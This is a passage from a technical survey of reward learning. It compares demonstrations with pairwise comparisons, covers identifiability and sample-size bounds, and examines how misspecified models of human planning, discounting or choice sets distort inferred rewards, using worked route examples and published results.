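| Lift to A | Lift to B | 50% | 50% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

The exact rates depend on $\beta$, but the ties don't, so the pattern of ties identifies the model even if nobody knows how careful the labellers are. With 100 independent answers per pair, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points. A "can't tell" option helps separate real ties from confusion.

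Real labellers' choices may fall between the columns' predictions. Someone with the weights from the delivery study and $\beta = 1$ would prefer the first option about 81% of the time for the first pair and 60% for the second. We can't use the study to predict choices for the third pair, because its vehicle always went where the driver steered it.

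## Choosing how much of each kind of data to collect

The results so far assumed unlimited data. With a limited budget, the best mix depends on how many candidate rewards each demonstration or comparison rules out. A single optimal demonstration usually rules out more of them than a single comparison does, even in tasks where unlimited comparisons would reveal more than unlimited demonstrations.

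### What one answer rules out

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each step, $R_w(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and nobody makes mistakes. The return of a trajectory is then $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the discounted sum of its features. If a labeller prefers $\xi^+$ to $\xi^-$, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot \bigl(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\bigr) \ge 0$$

This inequality describes a half-space. A flat boundary through zero divides the possible weights in two, and the comparison rules out one side.

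An optimal demonstration gives one such inequality for every alternative the demonstrator passed up. To use these inequalities, the learner must know the environment well enough to predict where the alternatives would have led.

As an illustration, give the three routes different floors:

| Route | Floor | Discounted tiled steps | Discounted carpeted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Tile, then carpet | 1 | 0.9 |
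| Medium | Carpet throughout | 0 | 2.71 |
| Long | Tile throughout | 3.439 | 0 |

Let $c_T$ be the cost of a tiled step and $c_C$ the cost of a carpeted step. The true costs are both 1, but the learner doesn't know this. A demonstration of the short route shows that it is at least as good as the long one, so $c_C \le 2.71\,c_T$, and at least as good as the medium one, so $c_C \ge 0.552\,c_T$. Comparing the short route with the long one gives only the first inequality.

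One way to measure the remaining ambiguity is to take the disc of all weight vectors of length 1 or less and calculate how much of it is still consistent with the data. The single comparison leaves 50% of the disc, and the demonstration leaves 11.3%. Adding a comparison of medium with long to the demonstration gives the constraint $c_C \le 1.269\,c_T$ and leaves 6.3%. Two comparisons, short with medium and medium with long, leave the same 6.3% without a demonstration, because together they imply that short beats long. A few well-chosen comparisons can therefore leave less ambiguity than a demonstration.

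### Small budgets and unlimited ones

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used this measure on a small gridworld with two kinds of cell. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, they studied corrections, where a person improves on a trajectory the agent has just carried out, and emergency stops. They interpreted a stop as a person's judgement that staying put is better than what the agent would have done next.

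The researchers tested each type of feedback with budgets of 1 to 20 queries, drawing 100 random sets of feedback for each budget and type. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights at every budget, and a single demonstration reduced it to a narrow wedge. Comparisons left a much larger region at first and came close to demonstrations only at 15 to 20 queries. With corrections and emergency stops, the region stopped shrinking while it was still much larger than with either of the others, because later answers mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown.

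With unlimited feedback, the order changed, and comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues say comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but their measurements up to 20 queries show only that the gap narrows. Comparisons come out ahead only in their calculation for unlimited data.

### When comparisons are strictly better

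Larian and colleagues claim in Proposition 1 that unlimited comparisons always leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited optimal demonstrations. The original two-route example, without the medium route, is a counterexample to the proposition as worded. The demonstration and the comparison both show that the short route is at least as good as the long one. Both therefore give the half-space $c_C \le 2.71\,c_T$, and more data of either kind doesn't narrow it.

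Half of the proof is sound for deterministic tasks. A comparison could have given every inequality that an optimal demonstration gives, so comparisons never leave more reward functions possible than demonstrations do. The other half is meant to show that comparisons leave fewer. The argument is that demonstrations never directly compare two suboptimal trajectories, so some reward function fits the demonstrations but ranks those two in the wrong order.

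Demonstrations may indirectly imply how other routes rank. If every step has the same reward, a demonstration of the short route shows that this reward is negative, which already implies that the medium route is better than the long one. Comparing more routes wouldn't add information about the ranking if they differ only in their number of steps.

The paper's appendix deals with such cases by assuming that at least one correct ranking does not follow from the demonstrations, which is very close to assuming the conclusion. The useful part of the result is therefore that comparisons are never worse than demonstrations in deterministic tasks, and are better whenever the demonstrations don't determine some ranking. The routes with different floors are such a case, since the demonstration is consistent with a carpeted step carrying twice the penalty of a tiled one, which would make the long route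 better than the medium one.

If outcomes are random, even the "never worse" claim can fail, as in the earlier gamble. Larian and colleagues' definitions allow random transitions, but both domains in their main experiments are deterministic.

The advantage of comparisons over demonstrations also depends on the demonstrator being optimal. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, comparisons of whole trajectories lose this advantage in deterministic tasks with one start state, as discussed earlier.

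### Results in new environments

Larian and colleagues also prove that feedback from one environment may not be enough for another. If every trajectory in a building crosses the same amount of carpet, no feedback from that building can reveal the penalty for crossing carpet. An agent that then moves to a building where some routes cross more carpet than others may choose a bad route.

Their teaching method, hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), therefore selects environments as well as feedback. It first picks environments that together provide all the available inequalities, then picks feedback that covers those inequalities with few queries. At each step, it chooses the environment or feedback that adds the most new inequalities. The baseline distributes the same number of queries at random across the environments.

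They tested this on 6 × 6 gridworlds and on LavaMiniGrid, where the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. Each domain had 50 layouts. They kept 10 out of the teaching and measured how much return an agent lost in those 10 by following the learned reward instead of the true one. In the gridworlds, HSCOT reduced the loss to zero for every type of feedback, and in LavaMiniGrid to nearly zero. Random teaching left a clear loss in both. The results are averages over ten repetitions of the whole experiment.

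HSCOT needed the fewest environments when it taught with demonstrations:

| Feedback | Gridworlds used | LavaMiniGrid layouts used |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 12.0 |

Under random teaching in LavaMiniGrid, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The most important thing to learn there is to avoid lava, and people stop the agent just before it enters lava. Two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so comparing them seldom teaches this.

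These experiments are better evidence for choosing data carefully than for choosing one type of feedback over another. HSCOT stops once it has covered every inequality, so the number of queries can differ between types of feedback. It also needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, and a researcher trying to learn that reward doesn't have one.

### Which differences the comparisons cover

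Comparisons reveal the weights $w$ only along the feature differences between the trajectories in each pair. Let $x_i = \Phi(\xi_i^+) - \Phi(\xi_i^-)$ be the difference in pair $i$. If a change $u$ to the weights satisfies $u \cdot x_i = 0$ for every pair, then $w$ and $w + u$ predict the same answers, and collecting more labels for those pairs can't distinguish them.

With noisy labels and $\beta = 1$, each pair's log-odds give one equation. Comparing short with long gives

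$$2.439\,c_T - 0.9\,c_C = 1.539$$

Costs of 1 and 1 solve this equation, but so do a tiled cost of 0.631 and free carpet. A million more labels on the same pair would only make the 1.539 more precise. Comparing short with medium adds

$$-c_T + 1.81\,c_C = 0.81$$

and now only costs of 1 and 1 fit.

In general, the differences $x_i$ must span the whole feature space, so with $d$ features, the matrix whose rows are the $x_i$ must have rank $d$. Drago and colleagues describe this as the usual condition for identifying a linear reward from Bradley-Terry comparisons. Pairs of equal length without early endings violate it because a feature that counts steps never differs within a pair, which is why those pairs left the offset undetermined.

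Full rank is enough with unlimited data, but a limited dataset can meet the condition and still be poor. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

shows how evenly the pairs cover the feature space, and its smallest eigenvalue measures the worst-covered direction. If half the labels compare short with long and half compare short with medium, this eigenvalue is 0.63. If 99% compare short with long, it drops to 0.018. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) assumes that the smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive constant, which excludes datasets with a direction that nobody compares.

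### Chains of pairs

Similarly, if the learner gives each trajectory its own return instead of using features, the compared pairs must link all the trajectories into one connected network, as they had to with several labellers. If people compare the short route with the medium one, and the long route only with some fourth route, the learner can't tell whether short beats long, because no chain of comparisons connects them. Features remove the need for this chain. If the learner knows the floors, any two pairs with independent feature differences determine both costs, which predict every other comparison.

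Being connected is only the minimum. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that for $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the total squared error of the estimated scores is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\lambda_2\,n}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ when each item has its own score. It is zero if the network falls into separate parts and small if long chains hold it together. For ten trajectories and a fixed number of labels, three ways of choosing the pairs give:

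| Pairs | $\lambda_2$ | Error bound relative to using all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 0.222 | 1 |
| Each trajectory with one shared reference | 0.111 | 2 |
| A chain from the first to the tenth | 0.011 | 20 |

When each trajectory is compared only with the next one in a chain, errors accumulate along the chain, so the difference between its two ends is hard to estimate. Comparing every trajectory with a shared reference is much better and needs the same number of distinct pairs.

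Shah and colleagues also studied numerical ratings. They found that the error shrinks at the same rate with ratings as with comparisons, apart from constant factors, even though a rating might seem to carry much more information. Which one is better for a given budget depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

### Known sample-size bounds

For linear rewards, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the usual maximum-likelihood fit. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

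$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl((\hat w - w)\cdot x_i\bigr)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted difference in return, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Halving this error takes about four times as many labels. The bound applies to comparisons of trajectories as well as single responses. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) measures error in nearly the same way for tasks where the learner can't observe the full state.

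A small error on these pairs doesn't guarantee accurate weights. Dividing the squared bound by the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ gives a bound on the squared error in the weights. In the example with two floors, this bound is about 35 times larger for the dataset with 99% of its labels on one pair than for the evenly divided dataset.

It does not guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems, an agent that follows the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. The three routes show how this can happen. Suppose the learner fits a separate return for each route, and all labels compare short with medium except one, which compares short with long. That label has a 17.7% chance of favouring the long route, in which case the fit gives the long route the highest return allowed and the agent takes it. The expected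 loss is 0.177 × 1.539 = 0.27, and further comparisons of short with medium do not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues address this with a pessimistic learner, which lowers its reward estimates for options with little data. It would keep choosing the short route until there were enough labels to conclude with confidence that the long one was better. They prove that its loss shrinks at the same rate as the bound above if the data cover good behaviour well enough.

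Comparison data can also come from ranking several options at once. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent. Treating them as separate comparisons still leads to the right reward with enough data, but fitting the ranking as a whole is more efficient.

When the learner can generate new trajectories as it goes, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it needs at most on the order of

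$$\frac{\kappa\,d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by eight. The factor $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring one option. It is 4 for an even split, 6.9 for 82.3% and about 1,000 for 99.9%, because near-certain answers reveal little about the size of a gap. Previous bounds grew with $\kappa^2$.

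Such results show how the number of labels needed grows, but their unknown constants make them unsuitable for setting a budget. It is more practical to fit the reward on increasing amounts of pilot data and see when its predictions and the resulting policy stop improving.

### Choosing the next comparison

A learner can save labels by choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that an answer to a comparison contains at most one bit of information. To get as close to this as possible, the learner can choose the pair with the highest information gain:

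$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(y \mid w)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $H$ is its entropy. The gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights. Suppose it has seen an error-free demonstration of the short route and considers all remaining directions of the weights equally likely:

| Pair | Learner's prediction | Information gain |
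|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | Short, for certain | 0 bits |
| Medium and long | Medium, 56% | 0.99 bits |
| Two routes with identical floors | Even split under any weights | 0 bits |

The last row shows why uncertainty about the answer is a poor guide on its own. The learner can't predict how a labeller will choose between identical routes, but it would learn nothing about the floors from either answer.

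Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty about the reward, using simulated labels on 12 control tasks with 60 queries each. Of the rules they tried for choosing queries, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five representations. Better reward predictions didn't necessarily produce better behaviour, since agents trained on the rewards from the different active methods performed about equally well.

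Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a rule from experimental design that doesn't require predicting answers. They collect a batch of trajectory pairs and choose the ones that most increase the determinant of a matrix like $\Sigma$, which favours directions with little data. In the example, this divides the labels evenly between the two pairs. Because the learner chooses a whole batch at once, several people can answer in parallel. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method reached the best performance of the three variants tested with significantly fewer comparisons. No selection rule can guarantee such a reduction in every problem, because in the worst case the number of labels must grow in proportion to the number of learning rounds.

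If all the trajectory pairs in one environment have similar features, choosing among them won't help much. *CRED* (2026) therefore lets the learner choose the environment too, and applies this to robots that learn which terrain people want them to cross. Unlike HSCOT, CRED doesn't require the true reward to be known.

### How much effort the questions take

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robots that had already received demonstrations in which the person neglected some features. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but give little thought to its distance from people. A standard learner treats this neglect as evidence about the person's preferences, and must then use its first comparisons to correct the mistake. Merker and colleagues instead treat the weights of the neglected features as unknown, so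 a robot that chooses questions by information gain focuses them on those features.

In simulations with a robot arm, this improved the true reward of the trajectories that the learner rated highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the gain over standard active learning was 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any combination was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

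In a study, 12 people each answered ten comparisons per task. Both the better starting assumptions and a message naming the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward. The message also lowered the workload participants reported, but some disliked focusing on one feature. The simulations showed that learning can stall if the message always directs attention to the neglected features, because the answers don't show how to balance them against the others.

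Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of another 12 people, who had given demonstrations by moving a robot arm by hand. Both groups filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more effort:

| | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

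Comparisons were less physically demanding than demonstrations, but no other difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that comparisons were mentally easier. The physical gap might be smaller for keyboard demonstrations.

These scores are for whole sessions, so they don't show how much effort one demonstration or one comparison takes. A short pilot that times both would help decide how many of each to collect. In Larian and colleagues' gridworld, about fifteen random comparisons narrowed down the reward roughly as much as one demonstration. Demonstrations would be the better use of people's time there if each took less time than fifteen comparisons.

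## How a wrong demonstrator model distorts the reward

A learner needs a model of how a person plans to infer what they wanted from what they did. Suppose a person in the two-route example usually takes the long route. Each row of the table gives a possible explanation for this behaviour, and the last column shows the better route for a well-informed agent with a discount of 0.9.

| How the person plans | Their reward | Better route |
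|---|---|---|
| Plans well | +1 per step | Long |
| Wrongly believes that the door from A to the exit is locked | −1 per step | Short |
| Looks only one step ahead | 0 for the step to B, −1 for the others | Short |
| Discounts at 0.5 | −2 for the step to A, −1 for the others | Short |
| Never noticed the turning to A | −1 per step | Short |

A learner that assumes good planning will conclude in all five cases that the long route is better, but this is true in only one of them. The error can also come from gaps in the learner's record, for example if the person saw an "out of order" sign on the door and the learner didn't. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about such gaps.

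Inferring the planning model from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Someone who likes walking and plans perfectly behaves just like someone who dislikes walking and always picks the worst plan. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner looking for the simplest combination of reward and planning model always faces degenerate solutions like these. The learner therefore has to assume something about how people plan, and that assumption will be partly wrong.

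### Mismatches that do no harm

Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model and the person's actual way of choosing misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mismatches are harmless. Let $g$ be the function that turns the person's reward into behaviour and $f$ the function that the learner assumes. The learner sees $g(R^*)$ and settles on a reward $R_H$ with

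$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

They use two standards for whether $R_H$ is close enough to $R^*$. The two rewards must have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. By either standard, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, the rewards $R_H$ and $R^*$ are equivalent by the chosen standard.
2. Any behaviour that $g$ can produce is possible under $f$ for some reward, so the learner never sees data that its model rules out.
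3. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour under $f$ are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
4. $f$ and $g$ differ.

If $f$ meets the third condition, it is robust to a different function $g$ exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some transformation $t$ that turns every reward into an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

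If $f$ is robust to $g$, then by the second condition there is, for each $R$, some reward $t(R)$ with $f(t(R)) = g(R)$, and by the first condition $t(R)$ is equivalent to $R$. Conversely, suppose that $g(R) = f(t(R))$ and the learner finds a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Then $f(R_H) = f(t(R^*))$, so $R_H$ is equivalent to $t(R^*)$ by the third condition, and therefore to $R^*$.

Skalse and Abate use this result to find what each standard model tolerates:

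| Learner's model | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies | Mismatches that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

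The optimal model is not robust to any misspecification because a transformation that preserves the optimal policies also preserves what an optimal demonstrator does, so $f(t(R)) = f(R)$ and no $g$ different from $f$ is left. In the two-route example, if the person makes a single wrong turn, a learner that assumes the person is optimal concludes that both routes are equally good, since the person has now used both. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the optimality assumption and works with sets of feasible rewards.

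The Boltzmann-rational model is much less likely to produce a wrong inference about the best action, but it can still misrank the others. Suppose a person takes the short route 60% of the time, the medium route 15% and the long route 25%, perhaps because the long route is easier to enter by mistake. The learner correctly infers that the short route is best but wrongly ranks the long route above the medium one.

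If only $\beta$ is wrong, the inferred reward is wrong only in scale, so the whole ranking is still correct. This holds even if the person's $\beta$ depends on their reward, as long as it is the same in every state. If their $\beta$ were three times as large in D as at the start, the learner would infer differences in D that are three times too large relative to those at the start.

Skalse and Abate show in their longer paper that some sensitivity to scale is unavoidable. Suppose that behaviour changes continuously with the reward but stays the same when the reward is multiplied by a positive number. Shrinking any reward towards 0 would then leave the behaviour unchanged, so every reward would lead to the same behaviour as a reward of 0.

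Confusing the two noisy models can reverse the inferred order of two routes. Suppose a person follows the maximum causal entropy model with $\beta = 0.5$, and one of the two actions in A is now disastrous, while every state on the medium route still has two good actions. The short route has the higher return by 0.81, but the medium route's extra room for error is worth 1.25 to this person, so they choose the medium route about 55% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that the medium route has the higher return.

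### Wrong discounts and wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong transition rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a model isn't robust to a wrong discount if potential shaping leaves its predictions unchanged, and isn't robust to a wrong transition rule if successor redistribution leaves them unchanged. The result on discounts holds in every environment except those where actions don't affect where the agent goes.

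The proof uses the fact that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount used to construct it. For example, the person might discount at 0.89 while the learner assumes 0.9. Shaping the original reward at 0.89, with a potential of −200 in D and 0 elsewhere, gives the step from C to D a reward of −179 and the step from D to the exit a reward of 199.

| Reward | Discount | Short route | Long route |
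|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | −1.89 | −3.387 |
| Shaped | 0.89 | −1.89 | −3.387 |
| Original | 0.9 | −1.9 | −3.439 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | −1.9 | −1.819 |

With $\beta = 1$, the person takes the short route 81.7% of the time under both rewards. The learner infers that the short route is better at a discount of 0.9, which is false if the shaped reward is the true one. Giving the agent the person's discount of 0.89 doesn't help, because the learner can't rule out reward changes made by shaping at 0.9, and those changes can alter which route is best at 0.89.

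Such a small mismatch distorts the inferred reward here only because a huge negative reward comes just before a huge positive one. Larger mismatches can distort it even when the rewards are ordinary. In the earlier choice between the long route and an emergency exit with a reward of −3, a person who discounts at 0.5 takes the long route 75.5% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 infers that the long route is better by 1.125, although with the true rewards and a discount of 0.9, the emergency exit is better by 0.439.

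A demonstrator's false beliefs about the environment cause similar errors. Suppose the lift goes to A or B with equal chance, but the person believes it goes to A 80% of the time. They will ride it more often than someone who knows the odds. A learner that is given the other rewards and models the person as knowing the odds will infer a reward of −0.54 for riding the lift instead of the true −1.

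Knowing more about the reward can remove the problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward that is non-zero for only one transition, in which case the discount does not affect which policies are optimal. If the learner in the two-route example knows that every step has the same reward, a wrong discount changes the size of the inferred reward but not its sign.

The November 2026 paper *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for an imperfect expert by assuming that one reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. This covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective, and it covers a wrong noise level as long as the rescaled reward stays within the method's size limit. It does not cover perfectly deterministic experts.

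A wrong discount doesn't fit this assumption so easily. Suppose a person discounts at 0.5, but the learner assumes a discount of 0.9 and an equal reward for every step. The learner infers a reward of −0.24 per step in a building with routes of two and four steps, and −0.31 in a building with routes of two and three steps. It can't explain the person's behaviour in both buildings with a single reward per step.

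### How large the error can be

In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct discounts and transition rules would lead to nearly correct policies. To test this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error with a distance called STARC, which they compute in three steps:

1. For each reward, consider all versions that differ from it by potential shaping and successor redistribution, and take the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares.
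2. Divide that version by its length, so that scale doesn't matter. A reward under which all policies are equally good stays at 0.
3. Take half the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when the standardised rewards are opposites. At a distance of 0.5, the angle between the standardised rewards is 60 degrees.

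By this measure too, a wrong $\beta$ causes no error. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount or transition rule is even slightly wrong, no error bound below 0.5 holds for every reward. The table above shows how this can happen, since a larger potential in D can make up for a smaller difference between the discounts.

They also ask whether small errors in the observed policy cause only small errors in the reward. That requires very different rewards to produce clearly different behaviour, which no model guarantees if behaviour changes continuously with the reward. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of −0.001 per step, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the short route 50.04% of the time. With +0.001, the demonstrator takes it 49.96% of the time. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, but even after a million trips the standard error would be 0.05 percentage points,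 larger than the 0.04-point difference between either figure and 50%.

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to 0, which are unlikely in practice. Setting a minimum size for the standardised reward, before the division in step 2, would exclude the example. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size would not be enough, because most of that size could come from shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged.

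### A worst case and a reassuring bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$ and measure the error in the demonstrator model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

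For any dataset in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who is as close as desired to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half its largest possible value. Each action in the dataset is also the demonstrator's most likely one, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky sample.

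In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter near 0 means that they like small numbers, and one near 1 means that they like large numbers. The only observation is the number 1, so the learner infers a parameter near 1. But this person likes small numbers and wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this bias hardly affects their overall behaviour, yet it accounts for all of the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the example places the bias exactly at the observed action. Such a person would also rarely choose a number in the interval, so more data would expose the error.

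The good news requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount $c > 0$ in every direction. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

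$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)\right]$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

With unlimited data, the learner chooses $\tilde\theta$ because it fits better than $\theta^*$ under the assumed model. The improvement in fit can't exceed the divergence at $\theta^*$, since the best possible fit has a divergence of 0. By strong concavity, the improvement is at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$, so this quantity is also at most the divergence at $\theta^*$, which gives the bound.

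The condition can fail in simple tasks, such as a 3 × 3 grid described by Hong and colleagues, where going up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. More importantly, the condition excludes the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's negative results. If changing the parameters can add potential shaping, the action probabilities stay constant along that change, so they can't curve downwards. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best. Their bound is therefore useful when the designer has already narrowed the reward down to a few parameters that all affect behaviour.

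Skalse and Abate also object to using squared distance for comparing rewards. Doubling a reward can move it far from the original without changing which policies are better, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

For a wrong discount $\tilde\gamma$ in place of the person's $\gamma^*$, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

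where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a reward. This can be very loose. In the two-route example with −1 per step, discounts of 0.9 and 0.89 give a bound of 3.6, while the actual divergence at the start is about 0.0001.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases cause errors more like the worst case or the bound. In three small gridworlds, a demonstrator could head for a distant goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the learner assumed neither bias. With both biases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the demonstrator's policy diverged from the one the learner assumed. The error also grew gradually in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing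 game, for simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

The researchers then collected games from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the learner's model of the players step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

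These results support the bound where its assumptions are plausible. Each task had only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the learner could not confuse rewards that differ by shaping. The model of the players also improved by being blended directly with the correct model, whereas in a real project a model might become more accurate about some habits and less accurate about others.

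In the earlier simulations by Chan and colleagues, the learner received demonstrations from irrational agents but assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$. Getting the type of bias wrong in this way sometimes made its inference worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial probabilities.

One of their examples is a short-sighted agent on a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice. It can reach a nearby reward of either 1 or 0, or a reward of 4 farther away, beyond a hole with a penalty of −10. A fully rational agent detours around the hole to the larger reward in both cases. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward when it is 1 but not when it is 0, so only the short-sighted agent's behaviour distinguishes the two cases, as with the short-sighted driver described earlier.

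If the learner instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, it misinterprets the same kind of trip. An agent that looks at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward. But a Boltzmann-rational agent would pass up the distant reward only if the nearby one were almost as good, so the learner infers that the two rewards are similar.

The driving simulation gives a measure of what short-sightedness can reveal to a learner that knows about it. There were four possible rewards, and guessing among them gives a log loss of 1.386:

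| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss after the demonstration |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The learner got about one bit of information, enough to halve the number of candidates, from the driver who looked three steps ahead, and almost none from the driver who looked seven steps ahead.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred the reward much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, such as a low discount factor for a fixed planning horizon, also worked better than ignoring short-sightedness. This suggests that it is worth identifying people's main bias in a task, even if nobody can measure it precisely. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations in several similar tasks and found it difficult without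 prior knowledge of the biases.

### Options the person never considered

A demonstration is evidence about the reward only when compared with what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

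Freedman and colleagues distinguish five cases by whether the person considered the best option and how their set of options differs from the one the learner assumes. The table illustrates each case with the short, medium and long routes, assuming that every step has the same reward, whose true value is −1. The last column gives the average return lost in Freedman and colleagues' own experiments, compared with a learner that knew which options the person considered.

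| Person considered | Learner assumes | Person's choice | Inferred reward per step | Average loss in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | Short, medium | Short | Negative | 0.04 |
| Short, medium | Short, medium, long | Short | Negative | −0.04 |
| Short, medium | Short, long | Short | Negative | −0.001 |
| Medium, long | Short, medium, long | Medium | Close to 0 | 0.228 |
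| Medium, long | Short, medium | Medium | Positive | 2.059 |

In the last row, the person chose the better of the two routes they knew, but it was the worse of the two the learner assumed they were choosing between. The learner therefore infers the opposite of the truth and sends the agent on the longest route it can find.

The experiments used four gridworlds with lava and a goal, and 24 pairs of option sets for each case. The median loss was 0 in every case, so most mistakes caused no loss. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

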